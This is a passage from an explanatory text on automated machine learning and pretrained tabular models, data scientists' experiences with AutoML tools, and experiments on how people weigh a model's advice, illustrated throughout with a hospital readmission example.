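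3. Run it. The program trains a real model with those settings and measures its loss. This step takes nearly all the time, so the program tests a candidate on one part of the data first and can drop it at once if it does worse than the current best.
4. Update. The program adds the result to its record, refits the cheap model and starts again, until the time runs out.

The second step balances safe choices against risky ones. In an invented example, the lowest error so far is 20%. One candidate will almost certainly have an error of 19%, so its expected improvement is 1 percentage point. Another is equally likely to have an error of 10% or 30%. Its even chance of a 10-point improvement gives an expected improvement of 5 points, so the program tries it first. The formula leaves out how bad the second candidate might be, because a failed trial only wastes time. In case the quick model's predictions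 are misleading, this version of Auto-WEKA picks every second trial at random.

### Past experience, combined models and network design

Auto-WEKA starts each search without using results from earlier datasets, and returns only the best model it finds. *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) introduced auto-sklearn, which uses results from earlier datasets to choose where to start and combines several of the models it trains. It searches over 15 classification algorithms and various ways of preparing the data, with 110 hyperparameters in all.

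Feurer and colleagues first ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 datasets and stored the best settings. They also described each dataset with 38 measurements, such as its number of rows and how unevenly its values are spread. When a user supplies new data, auto-sklearn finds the 25 most similar datasets and starts with the settings that worked on those. Feurer and colleagues compare this to the way specialists draw on previous projects.

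Auto-sklearn's other addition uses models that a search would normally discard, many of which are almost as good as the best one. The system starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the group's combined prediction on held-back data, until the group has 50 members. It may add the same model several times, which gives that model more weight. In one-hour runs, both additions improved results, and the stored settings helped from the first trial.

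Researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks through neural architecture search, which searches over how many layers to use, of what kind, and how to connect them. The search can take a lot of computation, because testing one candidate properly means training a whole network. Khuat and colleagues note that academic research on automating deep learning concentrates more on this kind of model building than on the other phases of the workflow.

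### Choosing the measure instead of the model

A search needs a number to minimise or maximise, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are readmitted, and the search has found two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted patients it finds, of 100 | 20 | 70 |
| False alarms among the other 900 | 10 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 85% |
| Balanced error | 40.6% | 21.7% |

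If the hospital asks for the highest accuracy, the search returns model A, which misses 80 of the 100 patients the hospital wanted to help. A model that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate, only one point lower. The data scientist, who used to choose between A and B herself, now chooses the measure that the search uses to pick the model.

Accuracy weights a missed patient and a false alarm equally. If *m* is again the loss from a missed patient and *r* the loss from an unneeded review, model A's total loss is 80*m* + 10*r* and model B's is 30*m* + 120*r*, so B is better whenever *m* is more than 2.2 times *r*. A hospital that thinks a missed patient is four times as bad as an unneeded review can set the search to minimize that loss, and the search will return B.

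The last row of the table uses the measure that Feurer and colleagues chose for their 140 datasets, because many of the datasets had far more cases of one kind than another. Balanced error is the average of the error rates in the two groups, so it too would select model B. But it also involves a judgment about which errors matter more. With 100 patients in one group and 900 in the other, it gives a missed patient nine times the weight of a false alarm, even if the hospital would weigh them differently.

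One of Auto-WEKA's own tests had this problem. The task, from a 2009 competition, was to predict which customers of a telephone company would buy a product. Only about 1.8% did, so a model that always answered "no" would have been wrong about 1.8% of the time. The model Auto-WEKA chose was wrong 1.74% of the time. That result is excellent by the measure Auto-WEKA used, but a sales team could have learned almost nothing from it.

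People make four other decisions that the search depends on:

- They choose the data, including what counts as the right answer in each past case. Feurer and colleagues define AutoML for new cases that come from the same source as the training data, and somebody has to judge whether that will be true.
- They choose the search space. Auto-WEKA beat a basic version of auto-sklearn on three of 21 datasets, and in more than half of its runs on those three, the best algorithm was one that auto-sklearn did not have.
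- They set the budget, which can also rule out candidates. Auto-WEKA scored any model that needed more than 3 gigabytes of memory as wrong in every case.
- They decide whether to accept the result. The formula always produces a winner, even when no candidate is any good. On a task with 28 possible answers, predicting the age of shellfish, Auto-WEKA's best model was wrong 73% of the time.

### What automatic search gained

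Thornton and colleagues gave Auto-WEKA 120 processor hours for each dataset and compared it with a random search through a standard grid of settings, which took 400 hours on average. On test data held out from both searches, Auto-WEKA beat both the random search and the best default method on 15 of the 21 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. It also needed much less of a specialist's time, though Thornton and colleagues did not measure this.

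Both teams hoped to help people without training in machine learning. The experiments partly support this hope, since a beginner who relies on one popular method can end up with a much worse model than necessary. But the teams tested their software on datasets, not with beginners, so their results can't show whether a beginner would choose a sensible measure or notice an error in the data.

Automatic search also found solutions outside the standard grid. For each dataset, Thornton and colleagues identified the model from the random search that did best on the test data, which no user could do in advance. Auto-WEKA's choice still had a lower error on nine of the 21 datasets. On one image-recognition task, it reduced the error from 64.5% to 55.9%.

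### How a search goes wrong

A search through thousands of candidates can find one that did well on the held-back data partly by luck. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Auto-WEKA reached an error of 19.6% during the search, compared with 22.5% for the best default method. On 300 new applicants, Auto-WEKA's error was 28.3% and the default method's was 27.3%. Auto-WEKA did best on each of the 11 largest datasets, where luck has less effect.

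Data leakage is harder to detect. It occurs when a model learns from information that it won't have in real use, which makes its test score too high. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people who have the same records of card payments. Alice investigates past fraud, so she can fairly test her model on a random sample of old payments. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he must train on earlier payments and test on later ones. If he uses a random sample instead, his model will have learned from payments made after the ones it is tested on.

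The records are identical, so somebody has to tell the software whether it is helping Alice or Bob. The hospital must make a similar decision about patients with several stays. If it wants predictions for new patients, it should keep each patient's stays together, in either the training data or the test data.

Such mistakes can change which model ranks first. For two datasets in which records belong to groups, Purucker and colleagues replaced the correct test with a random one. The resulting model rankings had agreement scores of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the correct rankings, where 1 means the same order. Automatic search makes leakage more dangerous because it will favour whichever candidate benefits most from the leak.

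People could catch some of these errors if they could follow how the search reached its result, but often they can't. Khuat and colleagues found that many AutoML tools hide how they build their models. They argue that this can make the models worse, because users who don't understand the process can't add what they know about the problem. Later interviews and surveys showed that data scientists also distrust such tools. Auto-sklearn's code is public, but its result may combine 50 models, which makes it hard to explain to a nurse why a patient's score is high.

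### Pretrained models replace much of the search

In 2025 and 2026, a different approach overtook the search for a model on many tables of data. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in a 2025 *Nature* paper, is a neural network that its developers train once, in advance. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with new cases whose outcomes are unknown. It processes them together and predicts the missing outcomes without training or tuning on the user's data.

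Neuralk-AI (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, a report on the company's own models of this type, explains how such training works. The developers generate a very large number of artificial tables. For each one, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, fills it with random values and takes some of the results as columns. It then hides the outcomes of some rows, and the neural network learns to predict them from the rest. With enough practice, the network approximates this calculation:

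$$p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, D) = \int p(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid D)\; d\phi$$

At the hospital, *D* would be the past stays with known outcomes, *x*\* the facts about a new patient and *y*\* whether she will be readmitted. The symbol *φ* stands for one process that could have produced such records. The formula averages the predictions under every possible process, giving more weight to processes that fit the past stays well. Auto-WEKA compares explanations by training one model after another, while a pretrained network weighs them in a single pass. The network works well on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones, so the developers' choice of artificial tables partly replaces the search space.

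Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, the main benchmark for these methods, from 51 datasets selected from 1,053. They ran 16 models about 25 million times. In those runs, neural networks and pretrained models for small data matched or beat gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and had long been the usual choice for tables. By 16 November 2026, according to Neuralk-AI, the leaderboard had 109 entries, and the top twelve were all untuned models. That view of the leaderboard leaves out complete AutoML systems. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that Kumo-Tabular, another untuned pretrained model, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods.

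In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Jäger, Erickson and colleagues compared the September 2026 version of TabPFN with AutoML systems and older methods on the same 51 datasets. TabArena rates methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. The difference between two methods' ratings indicates how likely one is to beat the other on the same test (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

| Method | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows |
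|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, no tuning | 1,866 | 1.8 seconds |
| AutoGluon 1.6, an AutoML system with a four-hour limit | 1,737 | 11.6 seconds |
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and combined | 1,474 | 2,951 seconds |
| XGBoost, boosted trees, tuned and combined | 1,352 | 693 seconds |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,203 | 1.9 seconds |

By the standard Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 would beat AutoGluon about 68% of the time and tuned XGBoost about 95% of the time. These figures come from the company that makes TabPFN. It timed the pretrained models differently from the others, so small differences in speed mean little, but the timing method can't account for the difference between two seconds and ten minutes.

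The ranking depends on the measure here too. TabPFN-3.5 has a higher Elo than Google's TabFM, but TabFM leads when models are scored by how far their error exceeds the best method's on each dataset. Jäger and colleagues attribute most of that lead to two datasets on which both models are nearly perfect, so a tiny difference in error is proportionally large.

AutoML systems now also search pretrained models. *FlexTab* (2026) compared two settings of AutoGluon 1.5 and found that a one-hour run did slightly better than a four-hour run, probably because the shorter run made better use of pretrained models.

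A hospital that used TabPFN would no longer have to define a search space and would need a much smaller computing budget. It would still have to weigh missed patients against false alarms, but only when it set the threshold for alerting a nurse. It would also have less insight into the process. Jäger and colleagues deliberately withhold how their most accurate version works, and the free licence for the published version does not allow production use.

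### Where pretrained models still fall short

Most TabArena tasks are like Alice's, in which the new cases resemble the old ones. Purucker and colleagues built a broader benchmark of 142 datasets, including tasks like Bob's. Pretrained models were clearly better than every other method on half the datasets, and at least equal to the best on another 20%. These models did worse than tuned trees and ordinary neural networks on tables with over 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers work for the company behind TabPFN, which makes their report of these weaknesses more convincing.

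TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later and narrowed the gap, but Jäger and colleagues found that tuned neural networks still led on grouped data, data ordered by time and large tables. Medical data show a similar divide. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small tables about diabetes and heart disease, but XGBoost led on two large collections of intensive-care records. It scored 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

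For readmission, a better choice of model may make little difference. One of TabArena's datasets, Diabetes130US, contains hospital stays of American patients with diabetes, and researchers commonly use it to predict readmission. *FTFM* (2026) reports that five pretrained models all scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on this dataset. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Such similar scores from five strong models suggest that the records limit how good the predictions can be. To do much better, the hospital would probably have to record new information, such as whether anyone at home can look after the patient.

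## Data scientists at work with AutoML, 2019 to 2023

AutoML took over choices that data scientists used to make themselves. Around 2019, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, began asking data scientists what they thought of the change. Most of the research consists of interviews, which can explain why a data scientist accepts or rejects a model built by AutoML but rarely show whether that decision was right.

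### Interviews at IBM

*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 data scientists at IBM, each lasting 35 to 60 minutes. More than half worked on healthcare projects, and about a quarter were consultants to other companies. The interviewers demonstrated software that prepares the data, builds several models and ranks them by a measure the user chooses. Only five interviewees had ever tried such a tool, so most of the answers are predictions. One said, "AutoAI is the future. I hate it, but it is the future." Others might have given polite answers because eight of the nine researchers also worked at IBM, which sells a product of this kind.

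The interviewees mainly expected to save time. A quick automatic model would give them a baseline, a rough idea of how well any model could do on the data. The consultants' projects often lasted only six or twelve weeks, and a good-enough model was sometimes all the client needed. One man had tested an AutoML tool on a problem his team had already solved. Its model did better than theirs, and they rewrote theirs to follow the tool's recommendation. He hadn't used the tool since. He wondered whether using it felt like cheating, or whether he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

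Several data scientists objected that AutoML software searches for the most accurate model when their clients often want something else. One interviewee usually rebuilt models from published medical papers, because hospitals preferred a published model even to a more accurate one. Another wanted to learn which factors were associated with an outcome and had little interest in the prediction itself. A third would favour a model simple enough for a doctor to calculate in her head.

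The data scientists also doubted that software could supply knowledge of the subject. Insurance claims, for example, may contain no entry for an emergency room visit, only several billing codes that together indicate one, and someone who understands hospital billing has to identify them. An interviewee who worked with patient records relied on a doctor because the same drug appeared under different names and in different quantities. Another pointed out that people learn a lot about their data while building a model by hand, and asked how anyone would capture that knowledge if the software did everything.

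Most of the data scientists expected AutoML to improve their jobs without eliminating them, although one manager predicted there would be fewer data scientists, doing higher-value work. Their confidence is weak evidence about the future of the profession, since they were judging their own importance. Their account of what the work requires is more useful because it comes from daily experience.

### Obstacles and workarounds

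*AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews, held between May and July 2022, with 19 people who had used AutoML at work. They ranged from a marketing manager to the head of technology at a healthcare organisation in Kenya, though nearly all lived in the United States. They had three main complaints: they couldn't adapt the tools to their own problems, they couldn't see how the tools reached a result, and they worried about the privacy of their data.

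Some users who couldn't change the software adapted their input instead. A researcher building a voice-controlled app found that its speech recognition transcribed "7 to 9" as "729", so she asked testers to say "7 to 9 in the morning". The Kenyan organisation was building its own AutoML system to handle Swahili directly and avoid losing accuracy in translation.

A research manager in China, who applied machine learning in traditional industries, said the hardest and most valuable part was turning an industry's knowledge into the goal of the search. In supply chain management, for example, somebody has to tell the data scientist what stock level is reasonable. He used AutoML to find good settings but said it couldn't replace the early work of understanding and defining the problem.

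Thirteen of the 19 users were concerned about privacy. One at a healthcare company would try a cloud service with public data but kept private data on local machines. Another, at a start-up that couldn't afford a full-time security team, thought a large provider would protect the data better than he could. Others removed sensitive details before uploading anything, though one of them pointed out that masking data can make the resulting model worse.

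Users also decided case by case whether to use AutoML at all. One let a tool retrain his model on new data in the background and deploy the result if it passed a threshold. He no longer approved each model but influenced which ones were deployed through the threshold he had set. Others avoided AutoML in medicine and similar fields, partly because they didn't know who would be responsible for a mistake. A data scientist at a travel company was willing to hand over simple, repetitive work but wanted people to make the critical decisions, since a tool can't take responsibility for them.

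Sun and colleagues recruited largely by word of mouth and through company mailing lists, and they acknowledge that their volunteers may be more active than other users. Someone who had tried AutoML once and given up would probably not have volunteered. The interviews therefore show that these workarounds exist, but not how common they are.

### Which phases specialists wanted to automate

The survey *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) found, as Sun and colleagues summarise it, that the amount of automation data scientists wanted depended on their experience and on the stage of the work. Interviews from the same year help to explain both differences.

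For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) spoke to 17 analysts and 12 managers from organisations of many sizes. Eight used AutoML or had teams that did, ten were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it. The researchers worked for Tableau, which sells charting software, and began by recruiting people they or their collaborators knew.

Several of these teams spent more time collecting and preparing data than choosing a model. One interviewee said the team spent 40 to 50% of its time combining data from different places. Another described a huge amount of code to prepare the data, followed by "a tiny bit of code for the model". The data scientists at IBM also said that finding and cleaning data was their biggest challenge. AutoML had therefore made the most progress on a phase that required relatively little effort from many specialists.

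They were still reluctant to hand over data preparation. One of the IBM interviewees thought AutoML would be most useful there, but others doubted that software could clean data or create useful features from it without someone who knew the subject. At the hospital, a program could easily fill in missing lengths of stay, but it would have much more trouble discovering that two wards use the same code for different things.

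Experience affects how much control a person keeps at a given level of automation. According to a manager in healthcare, people with strong technical skills want to customise everything, while those with less training prefer the software to do more. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland argue that experts can also benefit from full automation, for routine work and quick prototypes. An expert can inspect the finished model and replace part of it, while a beginner using the same automation has to accept or reject the whole result. The evidence about beginners is thin, because Crisan and Fiore-Gartland classed only one of their 29 interviewees as having no formal training in data science.

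### Transparency and trust

Data scientists often say they distrust AutoML because they can't see what it has done. Two of the users Sun and colleagues interviewed called it a "double black box", because both the model and the process that selected it are hard to understand. If this explanation is right, showing people more of the process should make them trust the result more.

A 2021 experiment with AutoDS, a system that builds models from data that data scientists upload, seems to support this. Sun and colleagues report that AutoDS produced high-quality models in less time, but that the data scientists trusted these models less, largely because of a lack of transparency. Since the models were good, some of the distrust may have been a mistake. Missing information might not be the only cause, though. The IBM data scientist who stopped using a tool had seen it beat his own team, and his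 reasons had more to do with his job than with how the tool worked.

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested whether more information increases trust, which they defined as willingness to deploy a model. They first asked four graduate students to spend 30 minutes with each of four commercial tools while thinking aloud. None of the students understood what the tools were doing to the data. The researchers then chose two additions that might help: charts of how each column's values were distributed, and a diagram of how the software created new features from existing ones.

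They then recruited 20 students with some experience of machine learning. Each student read two packets of screenshots from IBM's tool, which had built four models for deciding whether to approve a loan. The basic packet included the raw data and several performance measures. The other added either the charts or the diagram. The order of the packets varied, and the students rated both.

| | Basic packet | Packet with charts or diagram |
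|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Students willing to deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

This is a large effect for one extra chart or diagram. But Drozdal and colleagues measured only whether trust rose, and couldn't tell whether it was warranted. The added pages didn't improve the models. The researchers would have needed to include some flawed models to find out whether the information improved the students' judgement. Suppose a model had learned from information that the bank wouldn't have when a customer applied. The experiment doesn't show whether the diagram would have persuaded 16 of 20 students to deploy that model too, which would have done harm, or helped them reject it and accept a sound one, which would have made their trust more accurate.

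The same students used cards to rank 27 pieces of information by how much each mattered for trust. They put measures of the model's performance first. Knowing how the software created new features came 25th, yet nine of the ten students who saw the diagram of that process were willing to deploy a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts, which showed information the students ranked near the top. That difference could easily be chance, but the diagram evidently reassured students even though they ranked what it showed near the bottom.

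Another card, seeing how the software had divided the data between training and testing, ranked only 24th, which is more worrying because a bad division can inflate the test score through data leakage. The students therefore gave most weight to the performance figures and little to information that might reveal errors in them. They may have assumed that commercial software would divide the data correctly. Professionals might rank the cards differently, and Drozdal and colleagues caution that students' needs may not match theirs.

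Trust can also fall while a model improves. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland describe an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) in which people recruited online interacted with a machine-learning model. They became less confident in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. Perhaps correcting the model drew their attention to its mistakes. Given this result and the students' enthusiasm for the diagram, a change in trust is a poor measure of whether a design helps people choose good models.

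Professionals do try to check whether a model deserves their trust, but their methods have weaknesses too. One user Sun and colleagues interviewed, a software engineer in finance, compared AutoML's credit scores with those from her company's previous model and suspected a problem if they differed greatly. This check can catch a serious malfunction, but it would miss mistakes that both models make, and it might cast suspicion on a new model that corrects the old one's mistakes.

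Another user recalled a tool that reported only precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. At the hospital, a model that flagged ten patients, all of whom came back, would have perfect precision even if it missed 90 others who also came back. The user complained about a lack of transparency, but needed a specific missing number, which a more detailed account of how the software worked would not have supplied.

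Some data scientists don't want to see inside the tool. One at IBM said he would trust a tool that had been tested and didn't want to read its code. In companies, people may also lack the time to look. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland expected to find analysts using charts to guide AutoML, but many of their interviewees made little use of them because good charts took too long to produce and slowed the work. A busy analyst might never open the chart that reassured the students in the laboratory, who had nothing to do except read the packets.

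The tools have also changed since these studies. Drozdal and colleagues could diagram the steps AutoML took to create features and compare models, but a pretrained network such as TabPFN has no comparable series of steps. So its users have even more reason to test its predictions on cases like those they will face.

### Model building by non-specialists

AutoML also affected how much data scientists trusted one another's work. Because AutoML requires little or no code, business analysts and other people without training in statistics could build models. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found that many specialists feared these colleagues would automate bad decisions without noticing. A manager at a large retailer wanted only data scientists to have AutoML, and compared careless use of it to giving a child a loaded gun. An analyst in the travel business expected people to "make horrific mistakes and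 not realize they've made them".

A manager in telecommunications disagreed. The company's specialists could always build a better model, but they were busy with bigger problems, so the manager described the choice for analysts who needed a prediction this way: "You can either do good or you can do nothing." This manager's organisation used AutoML, while the retailer and the travel analyst neither used it nor planned to. But experience with AutoML doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a manager in sports analytics whose organisation used it also worried about the effort needed to keep inexperienced colleagues from making silly mistakes.

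Specialists protect their own position when they argue that only specialists should build models, and managers save money if analysts can do the work. But the two sides' arguments also concern different kinds of mistake. If the hospital's discharge nurse used AutoML to build her own readmission model, she would exclude returns for planned chemotherapy, because she knows they don't mean the patient was discharged too early. A data scientist who had never worked on a ward might include them. But the nurse might let the same patient's stays appear in both the training and the test data, and trust the inflated score that resulted.

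A person who notices a mistake may also be unable to correct it. In the interviews by Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, one analyst thought a person could spot a clearly wrong forecast more easily than the tool could. Others said some business analysts wouldn't know what to do next, whereas a data scientist might. Wider access therefore gives people like the nurse more say over what a model means without giving them the skills to test or repair it.

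AutoML removes the person who would have caught a mistake only if a data scientist would otherwise have built the model. If she would never have had time, the hospital loses no check, but it now has an unchecked model where it previously relied on the nurse's judgement. That could be better or worse than having no model, depending on how the staff use it. One manager whom Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed showed clients the results of a default model simply to start a conversation. A mistake there would do little harm because the client can object, but the same mistake could do real harm in a model that decided which patients received home care.

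An organisation can therefore allow many people to build models while limiting who may put one into use. A manager at a large financial company described a strict approval process for models with a financial impact. The hospital could similarly let the nurse experiment freely but require a data scientist to check the test before anyone acted on the scores. This would preserve the nurse's contribution, but it would also take up the time of data scientists, whose shortage made AutoML attractive.

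None of the interview studies compared the models that specialists and non-specialists built, so they can't show how often either group makes serious mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that less experienced users relied more on a tool's built-in features and were less likely to devise workarounds. They warn that such users may trust AutoML too much, but they base this on earlier research about laypeople and say their own sample is not suitable for comparing groups. A direct test would give nurses and data scientists the same records, with several planted errors, and count how many remained in each final model. It should also include nurses and data scientists working in pairs, since each might catch what the other missed.

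Crisan and Fiore-Gartland consider it heavy-handed to restrict AutoML to specialists, and would rather build guardrails into the software, such as alerts about possible problems with the data or the model. These could help with problems that are visible in the records, such as a column that is almost entirely blank. They would help less if someone tested Bob's fraud model in the way that suits Alice's, because the records for both are identical.

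## Experiments on people who receive a model's advice, 2018 to 2026

Researchers test whether people judge a model's advice well by using cases with known answers. Some participants decide alone and others receive the model's advice, and researchers compare both groups' scores with the model's own. A person and a model achieve complementarity when they decide better together than either would alone.

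### How advice can improve on the adviser

Suppose a nurse and a model each judge whether 100 patients will be readmitted, answering yes or no.

| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only the model | 15 |
| Only the nurse | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

The model scores 85 and the nurse 80. Someone who always picked whichever of the two was right would score 95, since both are wrong about the last five patients.

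With only two possible answers, the nurse and the model agree on 75 patients and disagree on 25. If she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it, her score with advice depends entirely on those 25. Let *a* be the share of the 15 good corrections that she accepts, and *b* the share of the 10 bad ones. Her score is then:

$$70 + 15a + 10(1-b) = 80 + 15a - 10b$$

If she can't tell good advice from bad, she sides with the model equally often in both groups. Then *a* equals *b* and her score is 80 + 5*a*. She scores 82.5 if she sides with the model half the time and 85 if she always does, so she can never score higher than the model.

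To do better, she has to accept good corrections more often than bad ones. If she accepts 80% of the good and 30% of the bad, she scores 89. But if she is so suspicious that she accepts only a third of the good corrections, she only equals the model even if she rejects every bad one.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation might help the nurse recognise bad advice. If the software shows that a high score rests mainly on an old diagnosis, and she knows that the diagnosis was a mistake, she has a reason to ignore the score. Many experiments had found that people decide better when a model explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of these and noticed that in every one, the model would have done better still without the person. Three of them reported these accuracies:

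| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the model is this much better, an explanation can help just by leading people to follow the model's advice more often, even if it doesn't help them notice when the model is wrong.

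Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer and its confidence level, and the others also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews highlighted the words or sentences that supported an answer, and those for law school questions were short arguments written by a researcher. Workers who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

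On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those given the simplest kind of explanation scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with the model's advice did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations didn't significantly increase this gain on any of them.

On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In terms of the nurse's score, *a* and *b* both rose. If she and the model were equally good, good and bad corrections would be equally common, so an equal rise in *a* and *b* would leave her score unchanged.

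Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from them to rely less on the model.

They also tried explaining two possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then followed the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who suspects the model is wrong about a law school question still doesn't know which of the other three answers is right. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw the most carefully written version found the model's assistance helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

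These results concern highlighted words and short arguments, which mostly draw attention to material the reader already has. An explanation that gave the nurse a new fact to check might work better. The researchers also left out ambiguous reviews, but the nurse must often decide about patients whose cases are unclear.

### Making people think before they follow advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that most people won't spend the effort to check every explanation, and instead follow a system's advice according to their general impression of how good the system is. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to interrupt this habit. One hid the advice until the user clicked a button, another asked for the user's own answer first, and the third made everyone wait 30 seconds for the advice.

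In the experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, a worker had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, and the researchers made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. For comparison, some workers immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and others got no suggestion. Each worker tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions in each.

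| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right ingredient despite wrong advice, but they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no advice at all. The overall scores were nearly the same. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the advice was good, people got roughly 72% right if it appeared at once, but only about 67% under cognitive forcing. People under cognitive forcing seem to have rejected more of the good advice as well as the bad.

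Buçinca and colleagues also report that the forcing designs made users less satisfied, although their evidence is mixed. People rated these designs significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could have been due to chance. The clearest link between satisfaction and performance is a correlation across participants. Those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That may mean that comfortable designs make people careless, or that trusting people are both more satisfied and easier to mislead.

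The designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The full task was to choose both the ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the model's advice was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly improved results on this task only for people with a high need for cognition, from 2% to 11%. High and low scorers improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient alone, so the inequality may depend on how demanding the task is.

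If the nurse has 80 patients, waiting 30 seconds for each score would take her 40 minutes, so the hospital might reasonably ask for her own judgement first only where a mistake would be serious.

### Cognitive surrender to a chatbot

Unlike the meal adviser, which could help with only one kind of choice, a chatbot will offer an answer to almost any question. Wharton Executive Education (2026), describing research at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, says people can now hand over their thinking on any subject at any moment. The researchers, Shaw and Nave (2026), call doing so uncritically "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from using a calculator or a map, where a person hands over one part of a problem but keeps reasoning about the rest.

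Their preprint, dated January 2026, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as much as they liked or not at all. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

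| | Worked alone | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, all participants | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because it covers only questions on which people consulted the chatbot, and some of them would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of how many people the chatbot misled. Because the chatbot was right on about half the questions, people with access to it got about 51% right on average, slightly more than those who worked alone.

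People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong, which is worrying because someone who feels sure has little reason to check. People who said they trusted AI followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

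One of the other two experiments added time pressure, and the other added payment for correct answers and feedback after each question. Neither change removed the effect, though Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback may weaken it somewhat.

The experiments record which answers people gave, so they can't show directly that people stopped thinking. A participant might have read the chatbot's short explanation, checked it and found it convincing. People also commonly followed wrong advice before chatbots, as the students did in the 1999 flight experiment. The chatbot in these experiments was wrong far more often on such questions than a current language model would be. The results therefore show how people respond when a chatbot errs, but provide little evidence of how often it will mislead them in ordinary use.

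### When people reject good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a model that is right. Researchers call the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm "algorithm aversion". The nurse loses a point for each good correction she rejects, just as she does for each bad one she accepts, and she could easily make both mistakes on the same day.

People are most likely to turn away from algorithmic advice after seeing it err, a reaction studied in 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues that Shaw and Nave cite. The workers who judged book reviews may have reacted similarly, and their caution helped. The model's errors were easy to see on that task, and these workers reported ignoring it more than workers on the other tasks did. People may also resist advice that they did not ask for and that contradicts an opinion they have already formed, which is one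 reason Buçinca and colleagues tested a button that let users request advice.

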